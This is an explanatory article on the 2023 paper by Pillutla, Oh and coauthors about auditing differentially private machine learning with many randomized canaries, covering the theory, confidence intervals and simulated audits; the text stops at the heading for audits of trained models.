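# Sewoong Oh and coauthors on auditing differentially private machine learning with randomized canaries

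## What a privacy audit measures and why it needs many trained models

A privacy audit is an experiment that checks a claim of differential privacy, the mathematical guarantee that a computation's output reveals very little about whether any one person's record was among the inputs. In machine learning the output is a trained model, and the usual audit needs hundreds or thousands of them. In *Unleashing the Power of Randomization in Auditing Differentially Private ML* (2023), a NeurIPS paper, Krishna Pillutla, Galen Andrew, Peter Kairouz, H. Brendan McMahan, Alina Oprea and Sewoong Oh tried to reduce that number. All six worked at Google Research, and Oh was also at the University of Washington. Oh had two earlier results relevant to the problem, a 2015 theorem with Kairouz and Pramod Viswanath and a 2019 estimator with Xiyang Liu.

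### The guarantee, and why a proof is not enough

Two datasets are neighbours if one of them contains exactly one example more than the other. Call the smaller one D₀ and the larger one D₁, and write A for the training algorithm, which makes random choices and so produces a different model each time. A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy (DP) if, for every pair of neighbours and every set R of possible outputs,

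P(A(D₁) ∈ R) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D₀) ∈ R) + δ,

and if the same inequality holds with D₀ and D₁ exchanged. The parameter ε caps how much more likely any outcome can become when one person's data enters or leaves. At ε = 0.21 the cap is a factor of 1.23, at ε = 2 it is 7.4, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000, so small values mean strong privacy. The parameter δ is an allowance for rare outcomes that break the cap, and practitioners keep it tiny, often 10⁻⁵.

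The standard way to train a neural network under this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step, it computes a gradient for every example in a random batch and scales down any gradient longer than a fixed length C, which limits how far any one example can move the model. It then averages the gradients, adds Gaussian noise in proportion to C, and updates the model.

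A proof has to add up the privacy lost over all the steps, and the resulting ε depends heavily on the method used. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) points out that plain addition gives an ε above 10,000 for an accurate network, which guarantees nothing, while finer analyses prove values below 10 for the same algorithm.

Such a proof covers the algorithm on paper, but the program that runs can differ from it. Pillutla and colleagues note that programmers make mistakes in handling small sub-batches, in calculating how far one example can shift a gradient, and in the privacy accounting. Researchers have also published privacy proofs that were wrong. In *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Lu, Munoz and colleagues (2022) give a reason to expect such errors to survive in use. A program that adds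 too little noise tends to produce a more accurate model, so anyone who picks the most accurate model at a given claimed ε is likely to pick a faulty one. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) describes the same gap between claimed and actual protection in today's privacy libraries, where programs combine many different components and are hard to test from outside.

### The standard audit with one canary

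The definition speaks of every pair of neighbours and every set R, so a single bad case refutes it. For one such case the inequality becomes

ε ≥ log( (P(A(D₁) ∈ R) − δ) / P(A(D₀) ∈ R) ),

and an auditor can estimate the right-hand side by training models. The auditor chooses the one extra example in D₁, the canary, so that its presence leaves a recognisable mark. R becomes the rejection set: the models for which the auditor declares that the canary was present. The two probabilities are then the true positive rate and the false positive rate of a detection test. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, credit this form of the bound to the 2015 theorem of Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath.

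The procedure runs as follows.

1. The auditor takes the training set D₀ and adds one canary, for instance a mislabelled image, to make D₁.
2. The auditor fixes a rejection rule, such as "the model's loss on the canary is below τ". Tuning τ takes a separate set of models, which the auditor then throws away, because reusing them would bias the result.
3. The auditor trains n models on D₁ and n on D₀, with fresh randomness each time, and counts how many on each side fall in the rejection set.
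4. The auditor puts a confidence interval around each of the two fractions and keeps the cautious ends.
5. The audit returns the empirical lower bound

ε̂ = log( (lower bound on the true positive rate − δ) / upper bound on the false positive rate ).

Step 4 guards against chance results. Tramèr and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a test flags one of N models trained with the canary and none of those trained without it. The observed false positive rate is zero, so the raw formula gives an infinite ε, but two more models could overturn the finding.

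If ε̂ is above the claimed ε, the claim is false at the stated confidence. If ε̂ is lower, the algorithm may be as private as claimed, or the canary may have been a poor one, and training more models with the same canary won't show which.

Suppose that the test detects the canary in 30% of the models trained with it and raises a false alarm for 10% of the models trained without it, and that δ is small enough to ignore. The rates alone give log(0.30/0.10) = 1.10. Two-sided 95% Wilson intervals, a common choice for proportions, lead to these bounds:

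| Models on each side | Lower end for the 30% rate | Upper end for the 10% rate | ε̂ | Shortfall from 1.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21.9% | 17.4% | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 27.2% | 12.0% | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 29.1% | 10.6% | 1.01 | 0.09 |

Each interval misses in the direction that inflates ε̂ about 2.5% of the time, so ε̂ exceeds the true ε in roughly 5% of audits at most. A developer who claimed ε = 0.5 for this algorithm would pass an audit with 100 models per side but fail one with 1,000, even though the algorithm leaks the same amount in both.

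Each tenfold increase in models cuts the shortfall by a factor of a little over three, which is the square root of ten. Every model contributes one yes or no, and the fraction of yeses among n independent answers strays from the true probability p by a typical amount of √(p(1−p)/n). Pillutla and colleagues write the resulting bound as

ε̂ₙ = log( (p̂₁ − C₁/√n − δ) / (p̂₀ + C₀/√n) ),

where p̂₁ and p̂₀ are the observed true and false positive rates and C₁ and C₀ do not depend on n. To halve the error an auditor must train four times as many models. Inside the logarithm it is the relative error that counts, so the smaller of the two rates does more of the damage: with 1,000 models a side, about two thirds of the shortfall in the example comes from uncertainty about the 10%.

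The number of trained models limits the ε̂ an audit can report, even when its test is perfect. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, calculated what 500 trials can show at 99% confidence if the auditor detects the canary every time and never raises a false alarm. The estimate is ε̂ = 4.54, whatever the true value, because 500 models without a false alarm are still consistent with a false positive rate of about 1%. Ten times as many models would raise this limit by only about 2.3.

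### Auditing before 2023

The first practical audits could run a program many times because they tested programs that answer simple queries and don't train models. In *Detecting Violations of Differential Privacy*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2018) built a tool that runs a program 500,000 times on each of two neighbouring inputs and looks for a set of outputs that appears too often for one input compared with the other. Every test finished within 23 seconds. The tool was tested on faulty published versions of the sparse vector technique, an algorithm that reports which queries in a series exceed a threshold, among other programs. One version did not increase its noise with the number of positive answers it could release. With a claimed ε of 0.2, its true ε was 0.35, and the tool found evidence of a violation up to about 0.3. The method covered only δ = 0.

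Liu and Oh (2019), in *Minimax Rates of Estimating Approximate Differential Privacy*, took up the case δ > 0 and asked how few samples would do. They fixed ε and estimated the δ that goes with it for a given pair of databases,

δ(ε) = Σᵢ max(pᵢ − e^ε·qᵢ, 0),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of output i on the two databases. The obvious method puts observed frequencies in place of the probabilities, but the function has a kink where pᵢ equals e^ε·qᵢ, and near the kink that estimate is badly biased. Liu and Oh replaced the function there with its best polynomial approximation and estimated the polynomial. With S possible outputs, the mean squared error drops from the order of e^ε·S/n to e^ε·S/(n ln n), so that n samples do the work of n ln n, and they proved that no estimator can improve on this rate.

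The gain appears when S is comparable to n. A canary test reduces each trained model to a yes or a no, so S is 2, and with S fixed the simple estimate already converges at the best possible rate. Auditing machine learning with fewer trained models would therefore require a different method.

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues brought the canary test to DP-SGD. They began with an ordinary poisoning attack, which stamps a white square on the corner of an image and changes its label. On a dataset of clothing pictures, it never gave a lower bound on ε above 0.11, even with the noise switched off, because it depends on large gradients and clipping removes them. Their replacement, ClipBKD, places the canary along the direction in which the training data vary least, so that even a clipped gradient stands out. On a dataset of shopping records, for a small network with a proved ε of 4, ClipBKD gave a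 lower bound of 0.46, compared with 0.04 for an earlier kind of attack.

That left a factor of almost nine between the measured and the proved value. Either DP-SGD leaks less than its analysis allows, or the attack was still too weak. In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) tested a range of attackers against models trained on handwritten digits at ε = 2. The weakest could only query the finished model. The strongest could insert gradients it chose and see every intermediate model, and against that attacker the measured lower bound matched the proved upper bound. The worst-case guarantee therefore can't be improved without new assumptions about what attackers can do. With realistic attackers, the measured values stayed well below 2. The matching result also took thousands of training runs and came from an artificial setting in which the training set was either empty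 or contained only the canary.

Tramèr and colleagues then used the method to audit Backpropagation Clipping, a published variant of DP-SGD. It had reached 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits with a claimed ε of 0.21, about thirty times better than the state of the art. They trained 100,000 models with a mislabelled digit in the data and 100,000 without it. The test flagged 4,922 of the first group and 174 of the second, which put ε above 2.79 with near certainty. The cause was a single error in the code, which divided its estimate of one example's influence by the batch size even though the calculation had already taken batch size into account. With batches of 4,096 examples, this made the noise 4,096 times too small.

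Tramèr and colleagues say they trained more models than they needed for a gap that wide; 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have refuted the claim at 99% confidence. They also trained 26,000 models to choose a good canary, 1,000 for each of 25 candidate images and 1,000 for the unaltered data, and discarded them all before the real test. Training this many models is feasible when each takes half a minute, but not when each costs millions of dollars. Exposing a subtler bug, with a true ε only slightly above the claim, would take far more than 1,000 models.

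The 2023 audit by Nasr and colleagues needed only two training runs. In this white-box audit, the auditor sees every update to the model during training, so one run supplies many noisy observations. The auditor also assumes that the noise is Gaussian. Under that assumption, a single number, μ, determines the whole trade-off between false alarms and missed detections, and the auditor can estimate it from common outcomes. The auditor can then calculate the ε that holds at a very small δ without waiting for events that occur once in 100,000 runs. The bounds came close to the proved values on ordinary datasets too, and the audit found bugs in privacy code that earlier audits had missed. Its estimates agreed with those of assumption-free audits when those audits had enough runs. An auditor who sees only the final model, or who doubts that the code adds Gaussian noise, cannot use this method.

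### Stronger canaries or better statistics

A stronger canary reduces the number of training runs needed because it widens the gap between the two detection rates. If the canary in the worked example were detected in 60% of the models instead of 30%, with false alarms still at 10%, then 100 models trained with the canary and 100 without it would give ε̂ = 1.06, which is higher than the weaker canary gives with 10,000 of each. Most of the work since 2020 has tried to strengthen the canary. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, also chose the worst possible starting parameters for the model, since the privacy proof assumes nothing about them. At a proved ε of 10, they measured 6.48 on the full set of handwritten digits and 4.96 on a standard set of small photographs, with access to only the final model.

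Better statistical methods give a tighter bound from the same canary and number of models, but fewer people had worked on them before 2023. Santiago Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues replaced the separate intervals for the two error rates with a joint Bayesian estimate, which considerably reduced the number of runs. Nasr and colleagues doubt that its approximations still yield a sound lower bound. Lu and colleagues used an interval for the ratio of the two rates, which gives tighter results from fewer models, but they set δ to zero, and it is unclear whether the interval is valid for other values. Both methods still take only one yes-or-no result from each model. Audits still normally use many trials. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) reports 10,000 for every audited result, which is feasible because it audits a single update on small datasets instead of a full training run.

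Pillutla and colleagues worked on the statistics of auditing rather than the design of canaries. They insert K random canaries into each training run, so each model yields K test results. If the results were independent, the error would shrink as 1/√(nK) instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of trained models.

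## Lifted Differential Privacy and the test with many random canaries

An auditor can put K canaries into a training set as easily as one, but interpreting the K test results is harder because differential privacy limits the effect of a single example.

### Why fixed canaries do not help

Suppose that an auditor chooses 16 canaries in advance, trains some models with all of them and others with none, and tests every model for every canary. Each model yields 16 results, but the two training sets now differ in 16 places. For such a pair DP gives only a weaker guarantee, known as group privacy. To derive it, add the canaries one at a time. Each addition multiplies the bound by e^ε and contributes another δ, so that after K additions

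P(A(D₁) ∈ R) ≤ e^(Kε) · P(A(D₀) ∈ R) + δ · (e^(Kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

With 16 canaries, the auditor can test a claim of ε = 2 only as a claim of ε = 32, which allows an outcome to become 79 trillion times more likely. The δ term also grows with the number of canaries. At ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it exceeds 1 once there are seven canaries, and no result can then contradict the claim, because no probability is above 1. Vadhan (2017), in *Errata to the Complexity of Differential Privacy*, corrects several results in a survey of the theory that had omitted a factor of K from this term.

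Under group privacy with 16 canaries, the detection rates in the earlier example give a lower bound on ε of only 1.10/16, or about 0.07, instead of 1.10. The extra canaries do not make up for this loss, because each is no easier to detect than it would be alone. Jagielski et al. and Lu et al. inserted several copies of the same canary, which does make it easier to detect, but then each model again yields only one result.

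The auditor could instead leave the canaries out one at a time. Let D₁ be the training set with all K canaries and D₀(k) the same set without canary k. These two sets are neighbours, so the claim under test stays at ε, and a model trained on D₁ still gives K results for the true positive rate. The false positive rate for canary 3, however, is the chance that a model trained with every canary except number 3 still passes the test for number 3. Only a model trained on exactly that dataset can give a result, and that model can't be used for canary 4, which was in its training set. Each result for the false positive rate therefore requires its own training run, as in the standard audit.

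### Earlier audits that reused models

Two groups had already drawn many results from each model. Malek Esmaeili, Mironov and colleagues (2021), in *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy*, studied a form of DP that protects only the labels of training examples. They trained a single image classifier after randomly changing 1,000 labels to wrong ones. For each changed label, an attacker saw the label used in training and another wrong label, and guessed that the one the model was more confident in had been used in training. If a fraction α of these guesses are right, ε is at least log(α/(1−α)).

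They justified choosing the labels at random by arguing that if the attacker's success rate averages α over random pairs of neighbouring datasets, at least one pair must reach α. They had no proof that 1,000 guesses about one model could be treated like guesses about 1,000 separately trained models, and they called that step a heuristic. To check it, they compared one model trained on 1,000 changed labels with ten models trained on 100 each. For their most accurate classifier of small photographs, the 95% intervals for ε were 2.9–4.0 and 2.7–3.6, respectively. For a less accurate one, they were 1.0–2.2 and 0.2–2.5.

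In *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022), Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues extended the shortcut to ordinary DP. They drew m pairs of examples, randomly put one example from each pair into the training set, and had the attacker guess which one. They warned that results from the same model are not independent and that the estimates "need not be faithful", then trained 6,666 models to see how much this mattered. For an image classifier with a proved ε of 10, using 10 or 100 pairs per model gave nearly the same estimate as using one. Taking all 1,000 results from a single model caused a large error when the examples were those most exposed to attack. For a text classifier trained without privacy, the shortcut underestimated the leakage.

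These experiments support the shortcut in the settings the two groups tried, but an audit's stated confidence also has to hold for programs nobody has tested. Pillutla and colleagues object that both audits ignore group privacy and assume independence without justification.

### The definition and its equivalence to DP

The ordinary definition of DP concerns a fixed pair of neighbours and a fixed rejection set. Pillutla and colleagues let the auditor draw all three at random. A training algorithm A satisfies (ε, δ)-Lifted Differential Privacy (LiDP) if

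P(A(D₁) ∈ R) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D₀) ∈ R) + δ

for every joint distribution of (D₀, D₁, R) that always produces neighbouring datasets and is independent of A. The formula looks the same as before, but the probabilities now cover the auditor's draw as well as the randomness in training. The word "lifted" refers to the larger space in which the auditor can look for a violation, a space of distributions over such triples.

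LiDP and DP are equivalent, with the same ε and δ. In the proof, lower-case letters stand for particular values.

*LiDP implies DP.* For any neighbours d₀ and d₁ and any set r, the auditor's distribution can be a point mass that always returns the triple (d₀, d₁, r). The only randomness in the LiDP inequality is then A's own, so the inequality is the DP inequality for that triple. Since the triple was arbitrary, A satisfies DP.

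*DP implies LiDP.* For each triple that the auditor might draw, DP gives

P(A(d₁) ∈ r) ≤ e^ε · P(A(d₀) ∈ r) + δ.

Multiplying both sides by the probability of drawing that triple and summing over all triples leaves δ unchanged, because the weights sum to 1. The left side becomes the average of P(A(d₁) ∈ r) over the draw, and the right side contains the matching average for d₀. It remains to show that these averages are the probabilities in the LiDP inequality. By the law of total probability, P(A(D₁) ∈ R) is the average of the *conditional* probability that A(d₁) falls in r, given that the auditor drew this triple. If the draw is independent of A, conditioning on it doesn't change the probability, and the proof is complete.

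The result is false without independence. For example, a program might compute one bit, "the canary is present" or "the canary is absent", and reverse it if a fair coin lands heads. Each output is equally likely whether or not the canary is present, so the program is perfectly private, with ε = 0. But an auditor who could see the coin before choosing R could put into R only the output that the program would produce with the canary present. The output would then always land in R with the canary and never without it, which would look like an infinite ε. The same mistake can occur in a real audit if the auditor tunes the threshold τ on the models under test, or if the canaries and the training noise come from the same random seed.

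An auditor who finds a violation of LiDP has therefore refuted the claim of DP. Random triples reveal no leak that fixed ones would miss, because if the inequality fails on average, it fails for at least one particular triple. Randomness is useful only for reducing the computation needed to estimate the two probabilities.

Malek Esmaeili and colleagues' argument for random pairs is the averaging half of this proof, applied to label changes. It also partly answers the objection about group privacy, because they chose each label separately, so one can hold 999 labels fixed and compare two datasets that differ only in the remaining one. Their assumption that the guesses are independent is still unproven.

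Definitions of privacy with random datasets are older than LiDP. *Pufferfish* (2014), by Kifer and Machanavajjhala, lets an expert specify which pairs of statements an observer must not be able to tell apart, such as "Bob is in the table" and "Bob is not in the table", and which distributions the data might come from. According to Pillutla and colleagues, one choice of these settings gives a special case of LiDP with δ = 0, which the earlier work had already proved equivalent to ordinary DP. Kifer and Machanavajjhala's proof requires each person's record to be independent of everyone else's. If records are correlated, as in a flu outbreak, learning that Bob is in the table changes what the rest of the table probably contains, and the equivalence no longer holds. LiDP avoids this problem because its two datasets differ in only one example.

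### The audit step by step

The auditor needs the real training set D, a distribution to draw canaries from, a threshold τ chosen beforehand, and a permitted failure probability β, such as 5%. Algorithm 1 of Pillutla and colleagues then runs as follows.

1. The auditor draws K + m canaries independently from the distribution. K of them, c₁ to c_K, are for insertion. The other m, c′₁ to c′ₘ, stay out of training.
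2. The auditor makes D₁ by adding all K canaries to D, and D₀ by adding only the first K − 1.
3. The auditor trains one model on D₁ and one on D₀.
4. For the model trained on D₁, the auditor records which of the K inserted canaries have a loss below τ. For the model trained on D₀, the auditor records which of the m unseen canaries do.
5. The auditor repeats steps 1 to 4 n times, with new canaries and new training noise.
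6. From the nK results on inserted canaries, the auditor computes a lower confidence bound p₁ on the true positive rate, and from the nm results on unseen canaries an upper bound p₀ on the false positive rate. Each may fail with probability β/2.
7. The audit returns ε̂ = log((p₁ − δ)/p₀), which exceeds the true ε with probability at most β.

The two training sets differ in one canary, so the audit tests ε itself rather than Kε. The auditor may test the model trained on D₀ for m canaries that have nothing to do with the difference between D₀ and D₁, but this step needs an explanation.

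Go back to the K datasets D₀(k), each of which lacks one canary, and let Rₖ be the set of models whose loss on canary k is below τ. LiDP applies to each pair D₀(k) and D₁. Averaging the K inequalities gives

(1/K) Σₖ P(A(D₁) ∈ Rₖ) ≤ (e^ε/K) Σₖ P(A(D₀(k)) ∈ Rₖ) + δ.

With fixed canaries, each term on the right needed its own models. With random ones, every term describes the same experiment: train a model with K − 1 random canaries, then test it for another random canary that it has not seen. The number k has no effect on the outcome, so all K terms are equal and a single dataset, D₀, can stand for all of them. The omitted canary also has the same statistical relation to the model as any newly drawn one, so the auditor can test the model for m new canaries and average the results. With R′ⱼ as the rejection set for c′ⱼ, the inequality becomes

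(1/K) Σₖ P(A(D₁) ∈ Rₖ) ≤ (e^ε/m) Σⱼ P(A(D₀) ∈ R′ⱼ) + δ.

The audit checks this inequality. A model trained on D₁ now gives K results for the left side, and a model trained on D₀ gives m for the right.

The substitution requires the auditor to treat the canaries symmetrically when drawing and testing them. If the auditor picked the last canary to be as unlike the others as possible, a newly drawn one could not replace it. Using a stricter threshold for canary 3 than for canary 4 would also break the symmetry, so each rejection set may depend on the canary under test but not on its number.

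The K results from one model are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. They are not independent, because they share training noise and other canaries, and the width of the confidence interval depends on how strongly they are correlated. Having more results per model could raise ε̂ substantially. In the earlier example, 100 models with the canary and 100 without gave ε̂ = 0.23. If each model gave 16 independent results at the same detection rates, the same Wilson intervals would give 0.88, slightly more than an audit with one canary gets from 1,000 models on each side.

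### A variant that trains only one kind of model

Some privacy guarantees use a different notion of neighbours, in which two datasets have the same size and differ in the value of one example. For this replace-one version, the auditor compares D₁ with a dataset in which a new canary c′ⱼ takes the place of cⱼ. Both datasets contain K canaries. Testing for cⱼ in a model that had c′ⱼ instead is, by symmetry, the same experiment as testing for c′ⱼ in a model that had cⱼ. The inequality turns into

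(1/K) Σₖ P(A(D₁) ∈ Rₖ) ≤ (e^ε/m) Σⱼ P(A(D₁) ∈ R′ⱼ) + δ.

Only D₁ appears in it, so the auditor no longer has to train any models with K − 1 canaries. The auditor uses each model for both sides, running K tests with canaries it was trained on and m tests with canaries it was not. Errors on the two sides may now be related, but the guarantee still holds because each bound fails with probability at most β/2, so the probability that at least one fails is at most β regardless.

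Pillutla and colleagues used this variant in their DP-SGD experiments, training between 125 and 1,000 models per audit, each with K canaries. An auditor who uses it has to compare ε̂ with the ε claimed for replacing an example. Replacing an example means removing one and adding another, so an algorithm that guarantees ε for adding or removing an example may leak up to 2ε under replacement.

### Which canaries to draw

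As in any audit, the canaries should be easy to detect. In an audit with several canaries, inserting one should also rarely change the test result for another. On their conference poster, Pillutla and colleagues phrase this as advice to make the canaries "orthogonal". If the canaries interfere with one another, the audit remains valid, but the results are more strongly correlated and the confidence interval is wider. For instance, if all 16 canaries were nearly identical pictures of a mislabelled shirt, a model that had learned one would pass the test for all of them, so 16 tests would provide little more information than one.

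Pillutla and colleagues adapted two existing designs. One is ClipBKD, the attack by Jagielski and colleagues that uses the direction in which the training data vary least. The auditor finds this direction by computing the singular value decomposition of a matrix with one training example per row. The decomposition gives perpendicular directions, called singular vectors, and measures how far the data extend along each. ClipBKD scales the last singular vector to make the canary. It then trains 100 models without the canary and gives the canary the label with the highest average loss. The adapted version picks at random from the last p singular vectors instead of always using the final one. For clothing pictures with 784 pixels, p was 284, and for shopping records with 600 features, it was 300. The canaries are still unlike the real data, and any two different ones are perpendicular.

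However, independent draws from a finite list can repeat. With 16 draws from 284 directions, about one training set in three contains some canary twice. An "unseen" test canary also has a 5.5% chance of matching one in the training set. Even a test that always identified which directions were in the training set would therefore have a false positive rate of at least 5.5%, so ε̂ could not rise above 2.9. This limit on ε̂ matters only if the canaries are very easy to detect, and an auditor can raise it by using a longer list or fewer canaries.

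The other design, which comes from one-shot privacy estimation, inserts gradients instead of examples. The auditor draws a random vector c with one coordinate per model parameter, and defines the canary's loss as the dot product of c with the parameters θ. The gradient of that loss is always c, whatever the state of the model. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so the dot product tends to be lower if the canary was present, and the auditor declares it present if the product is below τ. Random directions in a space of many dimensions are almost perpendicular. The larger network that Pillutla and colleagues trained on clothing pictures had about 270,000 parameters, and the dot product of two random vectors of length 1 in that many dimensions is typically about 0.002. The canaries therefore hardly affect one another's tests, and exact repeats do not occur.

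The two designs require different access to the training process. For the singular-vector canaries, the auditor needs black-box access, which means reading the training data, adding examples to it, and measuring the final model's loss on those examples, without looking inside the training program. For random gradients, the auditor needs grey-box access, which means inserting vectors of their own choosing among the gradients during training and reading the final model's parameters. Neither design requires access to the intermediate models, unlike the white-box audit by Nasr and colleagues.

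## Confidence intervals that use the correlation between canaries, and the savings measured

Ordinary confidence intervals assume that results are independent, but the K results from one model share its training noise. If that noise happened to be weak, several canaries may be easy to detect at once. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a paper on a software toolkit for privacy audits, makes the same point about resampling methods.

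Ignoring the dependence can invalidate an audit. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 16 canaries in a model always produce the same test result. Then 1,000 models provide only 1,000 independent results, but an auditor who counts 16,000 gets intervals a quarter as wide as they should be. Each interval would miss in the direction that inflates ε̂ about 31% of the time instead of 2.5%. Counting each model as a single observation would be safe, but the extra canaries would add no precision. Pillutla and colleagues instead estimate the dependence from the test results and set the width of the interval accordingly.

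### The variance of the average result

For a model trained with K canaries, let xₖ be 1 if the test detects canary k and 0 if it does not, and let m₁ be the average of the K results. The auditor wants to estimate the true positive rate μ₁, which is the mean of m₁. Training n models separately gives n independent values of m₁, and the error in their average depends on Var(m₁)/n.

The results x₁ to x_K are each 0 or 1, and reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Pillutla and colleagues call this an exchangeable Bernoulli distribution. With 16 canaries, it can be described by 16 numbers, compared with 65,535 for 16 arbitrary yes-or-no variables. These numbers are the probabilities μ₁, μ₂, …, μ₁₆ that the test detects one given canary, two given canaries, and so on up to all 16. Of these, the variance of the average result depends only on μ₁ and μ₂.

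To calculate it, square the sum of the K results and take the mean. The square contains K terms of the form xₖ², each equal to xₖ because xₖ is 0 or 1, and each therefore with mean μ₁. It also contains K(K − 1) products of two different results, each with mean μ₂ = E[x₁x₂]. Dividing by K² and subtracting μ₁² gives

Var(m₁) = μ₁/K − μ₁² + ((K − 1)/K)·μ₂.

The formula for μ₂ in the paper's main text omits a factor of 2, which the appendix includes.

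At a detection rate of 30% with 16 canaries, independence means μ₂ = 0.3² = 0.09, and the variance is 0.21/16, or 0.013. If the canaries are always all detected or all missed, μ₂ is 0.30 and the variance is 0.21, the same as for one canary. Even weak dependence raises the variance substantially. With μ₂ at 0.10 instead of 0.09, the variance is 0.0225, and the 16 tests carry as much information as about nine independent ones. At that level of dependence, the variance never falls below 0.01, so no number of canaries could provide more information than 21 independent tests.

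### Estimating the correlation from the models

μ₂ is unknown, but it can be estimated from the models. If the test detects s of the K canaries in a model, the fraction of pairs in which it detects both is s(s − 1)/(K(K − 1)). With 5 detections out of 16, this is 10 pairs out of 120. Averaging the fraction over all n models gives the estimate μ̂₂.

Pillutla and colleagues convert a variance into a confidence interval in two ways. One is Bernstein's inequality, which holds for any number of models. With probability at least 1 − β,

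|μ̂₁ − μ₁| ≤ √(2 log(2/β)·Var(m₁)/n) + 2 log(2/β)/(3n).

The other is the Wilson interval, which treats μ̂₁ as normally distributed. It drops the last term and replaces √(2 log(2/β)) with a smaller constant, which at 95% confidence is 1.96 instead of 2.72. The normal approximation becomes exact only as n approaches infinity.

A first-order interval uses only μ₁. Since m₁ lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most μ₁(1 − μ₁), and assuming this worst case gives an interval as wide as one from an audit with a single canary. A second-order interval also uses μ₂.

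1. The auditor splits the permitted failure probability in half.
2. With the first half, the auditor computes a first-order upper bound on μ₂ from the observed pairs.
3. The auditor puts this bound into the variance formula. The variance increases with μ₂, so an upper bound is the cautious choice.
4. With the second half, the auditor solves the Bernstein or Wilson inequality for μ₁.

The same calculation on the unseen canaries, with m in place of K, gives the bound on the false positive rate.

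Apart from constants and logarithms, the width of the second-order interval is

1/√(nK) + √(|μ̂₂ − μ̂₁²|/n) + 1/n^(3/4).

The first term is the error that would remain if the K tests on each model were independent, and the second is the error added by the observed correlation. The third arises because the auditor knows μ₂ only to within about 1/√n. That uncertainty enters the variance, which the formula divides by n before taking the square root, so the third term scales as √(n^(−1/2)/n) = n^(−3/4).

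In the worst case, the second term dominates and the width is 1/√n, as with one canary. If the correlation is no larger than about 1/K, choosing K = √n reduces the width to about n^(−3/4). An auditor then needs about 2.5 times as many models to halve the error, instead of four times as many. Increasing K beyond √n hardly helps, because the third term does not depend on K.

A fourth-order interval tightens the bound on μ₂ in the same way, using how often the test detects three or four canaries together. Its width can reach n^(−7/8) with K = n^(3/4). In simulations it did better than the second-order interval at ε = 1 but worse at ε = 8, so Pillutla and colleagues recommend the second-order interval, which is simpler.

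### The worked example with 16 canaries

If the earlier audit, with detection rates of 30% and 10%, uses K = m = 16 and measures no correlation between canaries, μ̂₂ is exactly μ̂₁² on each side. With 1,000 models a side, the second-order Wilson bounds are then 28.6% and 10.8%, compared with 27.2% and 12.0% for one canary. This raises the lower bound on ε from 0.82 to 0.97. An audit with one canary would need about 4,700 models a side to reach 0.97.

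| Models on each side | ε̂ with one canary | ε̂ with 16 canaries | Models a side that one canary would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 4,700 |
| 10,000 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 85,000 |

The saving grows with the number of models, from a factor of 1.5 to 8.5, because the auditor has to learn from those same models that the canaries are uncorrelated. With 100 models, the observed value of μ₂ on the 30% side is 9%, but its upper bound is 17.5%. The auditor has to allow for that much correlation, so ε̂ is 0.38 rather than the 0.88 calculated earlier for independent tests.

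### Bias from the other canaries

The example holds the detection rates fixed as the number of canaries grows, but in practice extra canaries make each one harder to detect. The simplest case is the Gaussian mechanism, which adds up vectors and releases the sum plus Gaussian noise. To test for a canary of length 1, the auditor takes its dot product with the output. The canary, if present, contributes 1. The noise contributes a random amount with variance σ², and the other K − 1 canaries, which point in random directions, add another random amount with variance (K − 1)/d, where d is the number of dimensions. The other canaries therefore make the mechanism look noisier, and so more private, than it is.

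Pillutla and colleagues call the resulting drop in ε̂ a bias, but ε̂ is still a valid lower bound, though a weaker one. For ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the variance σ² is between 4 and 5. With 64 canaries, the other 63 add a noticeable 0.63 to this variance in 100 dimensions, but only 0.0006 in 100,000 dimensions.

They computed ε̂ with both first-order and second-order intervals to separate the bias from the gain in precision. First-order intervals get no narrower with more canaries, so any fall in ε̂ as K grows must come from the bias. The rise in ε̂ from switching to second-order intervals shows the gain. In a simulation with ε = 4, 4,096 trials and 10,000 dimensions, the bias worsened steadily as K grew, while the gain levelled off. Values of K from 32 to 256 all worked well, including the default of √n, which was 64 here. The m test canaries never enter training, so adding more of them causes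 no bias, but the benefit levelled off at between 8 and 32 test canaries.

In a neural network, canaries can also interfere with each other more directly. Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, discuss audits that put many canaries into a single training run. If two canaries are similar, including one can make the model less sensitive to the other, which then becomes harder to detect. They chose canaries that were easy to detect individually and nearly orthogonal in the network's internal representation. On image classifiers, this reduced the interference and gave higher estimates of leakage than earlier designs.

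### Simulated audits

Pillutla and colleagues first audited the Gaussian mechanism on synthetic data, where the correct ε is known and each trial takes almost no computation. The dataset was a single zero vector, the canaries were random unit vectors in 100,000 dimensions, and K was √n. They chose the detection threshold on one set of n trials, measured ε̂ on new trials, and repeated each experiment 25 times.

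At ε = 2, the new method reached ε̂ = 0.67 with 1,024 trials, while an audit with one canary needed 4,096. It reached ε̂ = 0.85 with 4,096 trials, while the audit with one canary needed 65,536. The savings were fourfold and sixteenfold, growing with the number of trials as in the worked example. The measured correlation fell almost in proportion to 1/K and to 1/d, which is the condition for the fast rate.

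They also audited the Laplace mechanism, which adds a different kind of noise, and needed one eighth as many trials as with one canary. But ε̂ was at most about 0.25, although the true ε was 16.

### Audits of trained models

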